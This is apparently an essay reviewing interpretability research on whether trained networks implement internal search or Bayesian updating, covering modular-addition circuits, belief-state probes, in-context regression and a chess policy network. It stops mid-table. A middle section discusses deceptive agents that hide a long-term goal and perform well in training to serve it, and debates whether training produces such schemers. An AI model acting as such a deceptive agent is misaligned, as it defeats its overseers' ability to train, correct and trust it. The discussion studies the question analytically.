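In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms in them, which they called the Clock and the Pizza.

Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. With a modulus of 12, neighboring numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, the position of 1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can add angles with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B and a similar one for the sine. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which the network can do through attention, the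 part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Finally, it gives each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score about 0.87.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the center of the circle to its edge. Doubling 15° gives 30°, the position of 1. The numbers 0 and 1 also sum to 1, and their midpoint is also at 15°, but close to the edge. The midpoints of all pairs with a given sum lie on one line through the center, and the points closest to each line form two opposite pizza slices. A network can double an angle t using only absolute values, which its ordinary layers compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

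The Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center. When two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the center, so every answer gets the same score. The table shows the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-highest score.

| Sum (modulus 12) | Midpoint's distance from center | Lead under Clock | Lead under Pizza |
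|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some nearly are. The trained networks use several circles that space the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

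Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart with two measurements. The first compares how the scores change when each input's representation changes slightly. Averaging treats both inputs alike, but multiplication generally does not. The similarity was 99% in a typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network. The second, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

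The architecture affected which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where the network combines all tokens equally, to normal. Networks with weak attention learned the Pizza, and above a sharp transition in attention strength they learned the Clock instead. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock, probably because width makes the other layers more powerful. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

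### How different are the two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that these networks use different algorithms. They reanalyzed a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released. They grouped neurons by the circle they respond to, then examined the shape that each group's activations form across all pairs of inputs. In both networks the shape was a filled disc, which averaging produces, whereas adding angles would produce only the circle's outline. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They found a torus in a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

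*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that all these networks implement one abstract algorithm, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the sets overlap at the correct one. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The paper compares the networks to programs that implement the same method with different data structures. On this view, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

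Part of the original explanation was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing a layer's outputs for every possible input, but did not work out how the layer produces them.

The Clock and the Pizza are a weak example of different mechanisms producing identical outputs. The mechanisms may be more alike than they first seemed, and their outputs agree only on the top answer. The Pizza is less confident when its inputs are far apart, so the full set of output probabilities is evidence about which algorithm produced them. Posterior matching concerns the whole distribution, so in a better example, both mechanisms would give every answer the same probability.

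### A pair with identical output probabilities

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, constructed such a pair. One network has four units, each on or off. At every update, each unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units make random errors and are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is its state two updates later. The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time, and the output is the state of the unit two steps after the input.

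Without errors, unit 1 in the recurrent network returns to its starting state after two steps. In the first step, units 2, 3 and 4 each compute the parity of a group that includes unit 1. In the second, unit 1 computes the parity of their results. The starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 each enter twice and cancel out, while the starting state of unit 1 enters three times and remains. With errors, the output equals the input if an even number of these four unit updates go wrong, which has probability (1 + 0.56·0.60·0.66·0.70)/2, or about 0.578. Each factor in the product is twice a unit's reliability minus one. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303², also about 0.578.

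Suppose the input is a prompt and the output is a one-token response. Because J depends only on output probabilities, both networks have the same J for any reward function and any base model. If one network's output distribution is the exact posterior, so is the other's.

The recurrent network and the chain still differ internally. He and colleagues compare them using integrated information, which measures how much of a system's causal structure would be lost if it were cut into parts. One theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but they use it because outputs don't determine it and they can calculate it exactly. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain, where information flows only one way. They also prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input–output probabilities at any chosen delay.

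The match holds only for experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay, much as posterior matching holds only for a stated set of prompts.

### The cost of establishing a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues also work out how many trials an experimenter needs to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They consider every possible mechanism for which the claim is false and look for the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real network. The information distance D* is the evidence per trial that separates the two when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way:

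D*(θ) = max_w min_θ′ Σ wₐ·KL(Pₐ(θ)‖Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ ranges over mechanisms that would make the claim false, wₐ is the share of trials given to experiment a, and Pₐ is the distribution of that experiment's results.

Let α be the largest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. Any procedure that is sure to eventually assert the true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. At α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so the minimum average is about 300 trials when D* is 0.01 nats and about 30,000 when D* is 0.0001 nats.

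For the recurrent network and the chain, D* is zero if the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs, because every possible record has the same probability under both networks. Any test based on these records must therefore label both networks "integrated" equally often. If it mislabels the chain at most 5% of the time, it can correctly label the recurrent network at most 5% of the time, however many trials it uses. Likewise, if a lookup table and an internal search program have identical output probabilities, sampling more outputs can never show which one is running.

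A few internal recordings can tell the networks apart. He and colleagues calculated that the odds in favor of the recurrent network reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials when one interior unit is recorded, and after about four trials when all four units are, even if the sensor misreads 10% of trials. But when one of the four units goes unrecorded, one-step recordings can look identical for networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits.

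### Different circuits at the same accuracy

He and colleagues designed the parity pair, so it doesn't show that training would produce such differences. To test this, they also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then used activation patching to find the smallest set of units that could switch the output to match a different sequence more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

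He and colleagues found similar variation in Pythia-160m, a small language model that its developers trained ten times, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The task was to complete a sentence with the missing name. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John hands someone a drink, the right answer is Mary. All ten versions were 91 to 99% accurate. The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads, the separate units in each attention layer, between prompts with different answers. One head was enough to carry the answer in two versions, while four versions needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining version, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. That version was 97% accurate, and one of the single-head versions was 99% accurate.

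Some of this variation comes from the 90% threshold, which counts a set that works 89% of the time as insufficient and one that works 91% of the time as sufficient. But the threshold can't explain all of it, because the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one version and 23.6% in another. In one training run, the best head's share fell from a peak of 93% to 29% while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100%.

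These experiments show that the same training procedure can produce different circuits when only the seed changes. They compare accuracy, not complete output distributions, and five heads in one network could share the same computation that one head performs in another. The networks differ in how training distributes a computation, and the results don't suggest that some of them search while others don't.

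Researchers who can intervene on larger models can still test some claims about them with little computation. In instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, each of the form "at most k heads suffice". Each claim took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The usual method, which estimates a circuit's accuracy from 100 prompts, is less reliable. In small language models, it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

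### Does training favor search?

Training is more likely to produce some of the networks that give the right outputs than others. If researchers knew these biases, they might be able to infer a network's mechanism even when its outputs are consistent with several. The arithmetic results show that such biases exist, since changing the strength of attention changed which kind of network appeared. The Pythia results show that these biases don't always lead to a single circuit.

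In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that a bias toward simple solutions could favor internal search. For example, a network that outputs a path through a long maze could store every turn, but that takes a lot of information. A general method for solving mazes may have a short description. If training favors short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one.

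They also give a simple model of when search pays off. Training has a total budget of P bits of optimization to spend on N situations that each need a different strategy. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest of the budget evenly. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits to divide equally among situations, and learning a search procedure uses 600 of them but adds 20 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 60 with it. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 24 with it. Search gives each situation more bits once there are more than 30 situations, because the network learns the procedure once and can use it in all of them.

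Hubinger and colleagues also list reasons why training might not produce search. A limit on computing time favors heuristics worked out during training. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. The model also assumes that the situations have little in common, which isn't true of modular addition. A complete table of sums modulo 59 has 3,481 entries, but the networks learned compact geometric methods that also worked on sums they hadn't seen in training. Compression therefore doesn't always lead to search, although it might on problems such as mazes, where no similar formula is available.

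### Predictors and deceptive agents

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues compared the simplicity of a text predictor and a deceptive agent, a model with some other long-term goal that performs well in training because doing so serves that goal. Both need a detailed model of the world, so the comparison depends on what else each has to specify. The goal of predicting the next token is simple to specify, while the goal of satisfying human preferences is much more complicated, even for a model that knows a great deal about people. A deceptive agent could have a simple goal and work out what its trainers want when it needs to. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the case for expecting deception is substantially weaker for models trained to predict text than for models trained to satisfy preferences.

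A predictor also has to represent where its data come from, such as everything that appears on certain websites between two dates. They call this its "camera". A deceptive agent can work out the predictor's camera as it goes, but it needs a camera for its own goal, such as a count of the paperclips in the world. They think the relative complexity of these cameras probably determines which kind of model is simpler, though they don't estimate either complexity. They recommend collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible. They also expect that researchers will have to look inside models to learn how beliefs about the world are turned into predictions, because theory won't settle it.

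They suggest that adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning, or mixing in more pretraining, should keep the model capable of general prediction. That seems plausible as a claim about ability, but the penalty would be no higher for a deceptive agent that predicts equally well.

### Counting possible goals

According to a related counting argument, a scheming model, meaning a deceptive agent, could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. Since there are more possible schemers, the argument goes, training will probably produce one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, take this version from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* and argue that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize.

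Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. A function that gets those right can give any answer to the rest of the 100 million possible problems, so almost all such functions are wrong on nearly all the rest, but the trained network generalized. Belrose and Pope also cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. The resulting weights were often close to those of networks that generalize well, but ordinary training avoided them. Belrose and Pope attribute the counting argument's error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility without a reason to do so, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

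Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that the calculation should count programs rather than functions. If a program is a string of 40 bits, a general rule for addition that takes 10 bits leaves 30 free to take any value, so about a billion strings implement it. A table of memorized answers that takes 30 bits leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 strings implement that particular table. Counting programs therefore favors short rules and correctly predicts generalization. Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are two versions of one argument, and that the failure of the addition example doesn't refute either.

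This reply fixes the form of the argument, but establishing the conclusion still requires evidence that scheming is simple for a neural network trained by gradient descent. Belrose and Pope object that if "simple" just means having a short description in a language that suits the training process, calling schemers simple is another way of calling them likely. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. He also says that counting gives negligible evidence about models that, for other reasons, have no realistic chance of scheming.

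Another commenter cited a video game experiment that partly supports each side. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a network to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the network went right anyway, so training had produced a different goal from the intended one. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, even though many other rules would also have fit those episodes.

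Belrose and Pope also question whether internal search would lead to dangerous goals. They imagine a hospital system that generates several treatment plans with a language model, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest chance. This system searches, but they compare its objective to a Bayesian update on the language model's plans. If it considered vastly more plans, they expect it would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but not plans for blackmailing the hospital. The example shows that search alone doesn't guarantee coherent pursuit of a goal. However, the classifier's information is limited to past medical plans, and a network whose internal criterion drew on broader knowledge could behave differently.

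*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, the proportion of networks that scheme depends on how you sample them. In the comments, the post's author says counting still provides some evidence, but should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train models. The author's example is that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs.

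KL-regularized training starts from a particular base model and changes its weights in many small steps. The relevant proportion is therefore the share of such training runs that end in a network with search or a hidden goal, not the share of all possible programs or weight settings. The ten Pythia runs give this kind of proportion for circuit size in pretraining. Measuring it for search would require a reliable way to recognize search inside each trained network.

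## Small transformers trained on data with a known posterior

If researchers generate training data from a simple random process with a hidden state, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probability of every next symbol. They can then measure how closely a network's outputs match those probabilities and examine the circuits that training produced. These networks are trained only to predict, without a reward, and the posterior is a distribution over hidden states given the symbols so far. The prediction objective, like J, depends only on output probabilities, so the question about mechanism is the same.

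### Belief states

A hidden Markov model moves at random among a set of hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

Several of these studies use a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. In one version, the process has a 70% chance of staying in its current state and a 15% chance of moving to each of the others. State 1 emits A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. State 2 emits B 60% of the time and the other two symbols 20% each, and state 3 does the same with C.

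Before any symbol appears, each state has probability 1/3. If the first symbol is A, the observer multiplies these by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the chances that each state emits A, and rescales them to get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The state may then change, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.6·0.7 + 0.4·0.15 = 0.48, and the others have 0.26 each. If the second symbol is B, the observer multiplies by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Dividing by their sum, 0.304, gives a new belief state of about 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. In general,

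η′ = ηTₓ/sum(ηTₓ)

where η is the old belief state and the matrix Tₓ holds the probability of each move together with emitting symbol x.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They then fitted a linear probe from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the exact belief states. The belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle with one corner per hidden state, and the probe recovered the same fractal from the activations. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe mapped all the activations to the center of the triangle. The probe's error fell during training as the network's predictions improved.

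A second process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it helps determine the third. The network's activations distinguished cases like this, where the next-bit probabilities are the same but the consequences for later bits differ. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and followed differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore contained information about later symbols that the current prediction didn't need. This isn't look-ahead in the sense used here, because the information didn't affect the present output.

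Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this second process perfectly, even though a linear probe can't recover the belief states from it. A transformer can therefore predict perfectly without the representation that training produced. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether a circuit in their own networks performs Bayesian updates.

### A parallel version of a recursive update

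The exact update computes each belief state from the one before. An attention layer processes all positions at once, so it can't finish computing the belief at one position before starting on the next. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a layer could compute instead and compares the result with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

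In their constrained update, each past symbol contributes a separate correction to the initial belief:

r = π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol at s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any symbols, and the sum runs over all positions s so far. In the version of Mess3 above, a symbol's correction is multiplied by 0.55 with each further step. The first A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.27, and one step later that correction has shrunk to about 0.15. The table compares the two updates.

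| Symbols seen | Exact probability of state 1 | Constrained value for state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A repeated many times | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| A, A, if each state emits its own symbol 90% of the time | 0.97 | 1.21 |

The exact and constrained updates agree after one symbol and then diverge, because the constrained update treats each symbol as if it were the only evidence. In the exact update, a second A changes the belief less because the observer already expected state 1. With clearer symbols, the constrained values are not valid probabilities (last row).

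In the trained networks, attention weights decayed with distance at the predicted rate, and attention added vectors that pointed toward the three corners of the triangle. Just after attention, the activations formed the constrained pattern. The next layer, which works on each position separately, transformed that pattern into one close to the exact belief states. Piotrowski and colleagues do not fully explain this second step. The constrained formula fit best when each state emitted its own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, and the fit worsened gradually outside that range.

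They also predicted when a single attention head would fail. If the process moves to each other state more than a third of the time, seeing A makes state 1 more likely now but less likely one step later. The correction must then alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, networks with one head performed worse on these processes, while networks with two heads could add and subtract corrections and matched well. This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a probe alone, because the theory specified attention patterns and vectors that the researchers could check in the trained weights. However, the embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction.

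So a network can have nearly Bayesian outputs without applying Bayes' rule step by step. It adds up approximate corrections in parallel, then fixes the error in the total.

### Measuring the match in bits

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) measures how closely a transformer's predictions can match the exact posterior on tasks too varied to memorize. The first task uses random bijections, which pair each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network is given some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The exact posterior gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 4.32 bits at the start, 3.32 bits after ten pairs and 1 bit when two outputs remain.

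In the second task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. The sequence begins with a description of that model's probabilities, so the network has to track the hidden state but doesn't have to infer the probabilities from data.

For each task they trained a transformer with about 2.7 million weights and compared the entropy of its predictions with the exact entropy. The average error was 0.003 bits on bijections and 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov models. Different distributions can have equal entropy, so they also report KL divergences, about 0.0008 and 0.0001 nats respectively. The match is close on either measure, but the second divergence conflicts with the average total variation distance they report, 0.018, because a divergence of 0.0001 nats implies a distance of at most about 0.007.

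A network can match the posterior on bijections without reasoning about 10¹⁸ hypotheses. It only needs to keep track of the outputs it has seen and spread its probability evenly over the rest. The researchers describe the network as eliminating hypotheses, but its outputs are equally consistent with this short rule.

The hidden Markov network was trained on sequences of 20 symbols, and its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take this smooth increase as evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position. They also trained a version without attention in its last two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, the maximum possible entropy for five options is 2.32 bits. So two networks can both look nearly Bayesian at the training length and behave very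 differently on longer inputs.

### Other architectures and the geometry of attention

The same study compared transformers with Mamba, an LSTM and an MLP. Mamba keeps a running summary of the sequence, and each input controls how the summary changes. An LSTM is an older recurrent network, and an MLP is a feed-forward network without attention or recurrence. In a third task, which tested recall, the network receives 16 pairs of symbols and later has to return the partner of a given symbol.

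| Network | Error on bijections (bits) | Error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by what each task requires. Bijections require a growing record of fixed facts, hidden Markov models require a belief that changes over time, and recall requires access to any earlier item by its content. They say their results describe what each architecture learned under their training procedure, not the limits of what it can learn. The transformer's error of 0.049 bits here is about 650 times its error in the main experiment. They attribute the difference to using a smaller model for the comparison, but report almost the same size for both models, so the near-exact result may depend on details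 of training.

Mamba and the transformer both track hidden states well, but in different ways. Mamba has no attention, and its last-layer activations form five clusters, one per hidden state.

The researchers describe three stages in the bijection transformer. The first layer gives each input its own direction, the middle layers focus attention on the possibilities that remain, and the late layers arrange activations along a curve ordered by uncertainty. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered more than any other head. These removals show that the parts are necessary, but not that each part performs the step the researchers assign to it.

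The evidence for the first stage is weaker than it looks. The average cosine between directions was 0.052, where zero means exact right angles, and the researchers compare this with 0.082 for random vectors. But a formula in their companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), gives about 0.058 for random vectors of that size. For the hidden Markov network, the formula gives 0.050 and the researchers measured 0.061, so the directions were further from right angles, on average, than random vectors would be.

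### From small networks to language models

The companion paper looks for the same geometry in language models from six families, including Pythia and Llama, but does not claim that they compute true posteriors for natural language. In most of them, last-layer activations varied along a main direction that correlated with the model's uncertainty. The researchers then gave the models examples of words labeled positive or negative and calculated how uncertain a Bayesian observer would be. The models' entropy differed from the Bayesian observer's by 0.23 to 0.59 bits, which is a lot given that the maximum entropy for two labels is 1 bit.

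They also removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M. The correlation between that direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's match to the Bayesian calculation changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the computation but doesn't carry it out. Some of the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports in one place that a single direction accounts for 80% of the variation in Pythia-410M across mixed topics, and in another that it accounts for 12 to 25%.

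*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports better evidence that language models use belief states. The researchers gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. The shift may come only from the part of the belief that determines the next symbol, and the researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

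The match is looser in natural-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choices. A 110-million-weight transformer trained on this text tracked the variable, but the best probe reached an R² of only 0.49. A probe of another transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped at random among its values, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the signal comes from recognizing the current value rather than from knowing how it changes.

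In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that language models do not perform optimal recursive inference. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model and found that its attention concentrated on recent symbols. Its output weights nearly equaled those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight symbols. In larger pretrained models, the quantities computed by such predictors had the strongest causal effect on outputs across the settings they tested. A probe could accurately read belief states from one of these models, OLMo-2-1B, but swapping all the activations at the probed position and layer did not steer its predictions.

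These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The constrained update of Piotrowski and colleagues is itself a linear function of past symbols, with weights that shrink with distance. In the version of Mess3 above, less than 1% of a symbol's original correction remains after eight steps, so a predictor that dropped older symbols would give nearly the same outputs. Each description captures part of a computation that approximates the posterior mostly from recent evidence, and none of them involves comparing plans.

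### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

In-context linear regression is a case where the network's internal computation resembles an optimization algorithm. The prompt contains input-output pairs that follow an unknown linear rule, and the network must predict the output for a new input. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to estimate the rule in its activations.

Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers do this by gradient descent. As *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) recounts, they constructed a simplified attention layer that performs one step of it. For a rule y = wx, gradient descent can start at w = 0 and reduce the squared error on the example pairs. With step size c, the first step gives

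w = c·Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is c·Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). An attention layer without the usual normalization computes the same sum if it compares x with each xᵢ and adds up the yᵢ in proportion.

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct w is 2. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is 10. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives w = 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. A stack of layers could perform these steps in turn. The closed-form solution divides 10 by Σ xᵢ², which is 5, and gets 2 directly. A single gradient step of size 0.2 also gives 2, so one output on this prompt is consistent with both methods.

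Later work supports a broader version of the claim. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) notes that stacked layers can correct for the curvature of the error and so improve on plain gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the account to classification, using a variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradient at each step. But in the study of the closed-form solution, the trained transformer mainly learned to calculate that solution, including the division, rather than to perform gradient descent. The work on logistic regression also cites a finding that inputs designed to fool a transformer transfer poorly to classical algorithms, and even to transformers trained from other random seeds, so networks that agree on ordinary prompts can compute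 different functions.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested regression, using six noisy examples of an unknown rule with three weights. Their transformer ended 0.034 nats from the exact posterior prediction, compared with 0.22 nats for an MLP. The transformer's match is much looser than on the other tasks, and it can't show whether the network uses gradient descent or a direct formula.

### Whether an inner algorithm counts as search

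Computing a closed-form solution isn't internal search, because it doesn't involve scoring candidates and selecting one. Taking one gradient step from zero isn't internal search either, because it computes a single weighted sum.

Several gradient steps are harder to classify. I would call them inner optimization but not search in the sense used here, though a stricter or looser definition would change that. The values 1, 1.5 and 1.75 are successive candidates for w, and each step uses the remaining error to find a better one. Gradient descent is the standard example of an optimization algorithm, and many people would call this a local search. But the network never has to compare the squared errors of two candidates and choose the better one. The criterion may exist only in the update formula, with no separate representation that a researcher could change to redirect the result. Even under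 a looser definition, the network is optimizing its fit to the examples in the prompt, which doesn't make it steer toward an outcome in the world.

The belief-state networks carry a whole distribution forward without selecting any possibility from it. Belief updating does assign a number to every possibility, which could look like scoring candidates, but if that counted as search, every language model would be doing search, because they all assign a probability to each token.

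The researchers found no search in these networks, which match the posterior almost exactly, but the tasks hardly require it. With five hidden states, one exact update takes a few dozen multiplications and depends only on symbols that have already appeared. When a reward depends on how a text ends, the posterior also depends on what could come next. Shai and colleagues add that for board games or natural language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so the network would have to compress it. A network that compresses its belief state may use a different method from the ones that work for three or five states.

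## Chess and Sokoban networks: learned look-ahead in game players

In a board game, as in a text with a reward at the end, the value of a choice depends on what can follow it. Researchers have studied how two trained networks handle this. One is the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and the other plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Both can choose moves without a search program, and some of their activations represent later moves and affect the present one. The Sokoban network also has most of the parts of a search procedure, which researchers have not shown for the chess network.

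### A chess network fitted to search results

Leela normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, uses the network to evaluate the position at the end, and updates its estimates for the moves along the way. It visits moves more often if they have a high policy probability or have led to good results, and Leela plays the move visited most.

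To find out what the network does by itself, researchers remove the search program and run the policy once per position. Most of them use a version that is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

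The training data come from games that Leela plays against itself with search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the target for each position is the share of search visits that each move received. If the search visited three moves 600, 160 and 40 times, the target is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the target and the policy, which equals KL(target‖policy) plus a constant, so the policy network learns by distribution matching. Because the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, it does not reward reproducing the steps of the search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) likewise describes the training of a newer Leela network as supervised imitation of recorded search statistics rather than online reinforcement learning.

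### The search distribution as a KL-regularized optimum

The visit shares are themselves close to the solution of a KL-regularized problem. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved this for AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose method Leela follows. At each step, AlphaZero's search visits the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·π(a)·√N/(1 + n(a))

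Here Q(a) is the current estimate of the result after a, π(a) is the policy network's probability, n(a) counts the visits to a, N is the total number of visits and c is a constant. The second term directs visits to moves that have a high policy probability but few visits so far. Grill and colleagues showed that the resulting visit shares track the distribution y that maximizes

Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖y)

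where λ = c·√N/(A + N) and A is the number of legal moves. Like the fine-tuning objective J, this is an expected score minus a penalty for leaving a starting distribution. But the divergence runs the other way. Fine-tuning penalizes KL(new‖old), which averages over outputs of the new distribution, whereas the search penalizes KL(old‖new), which averages over moves from the old one.

The two penalties have different solutions:

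- Fine-tuning: y(a) = π(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)/Z
- Tree search: y(a) = λ·π(a)/(α − Q(a))

The constant α, like Z, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the policy gives probability 0.7 to a losing move (score −1), 0.2 to a drawing move (score 0) and 0.1 to a winning move (score 1). The table shows the solutions for a strong and a weak penalty.

| Penalty | Losing, drawing, winning at λ = 1 | Losing, drawing, winning at λ = 0.25 |
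|---|---|---|
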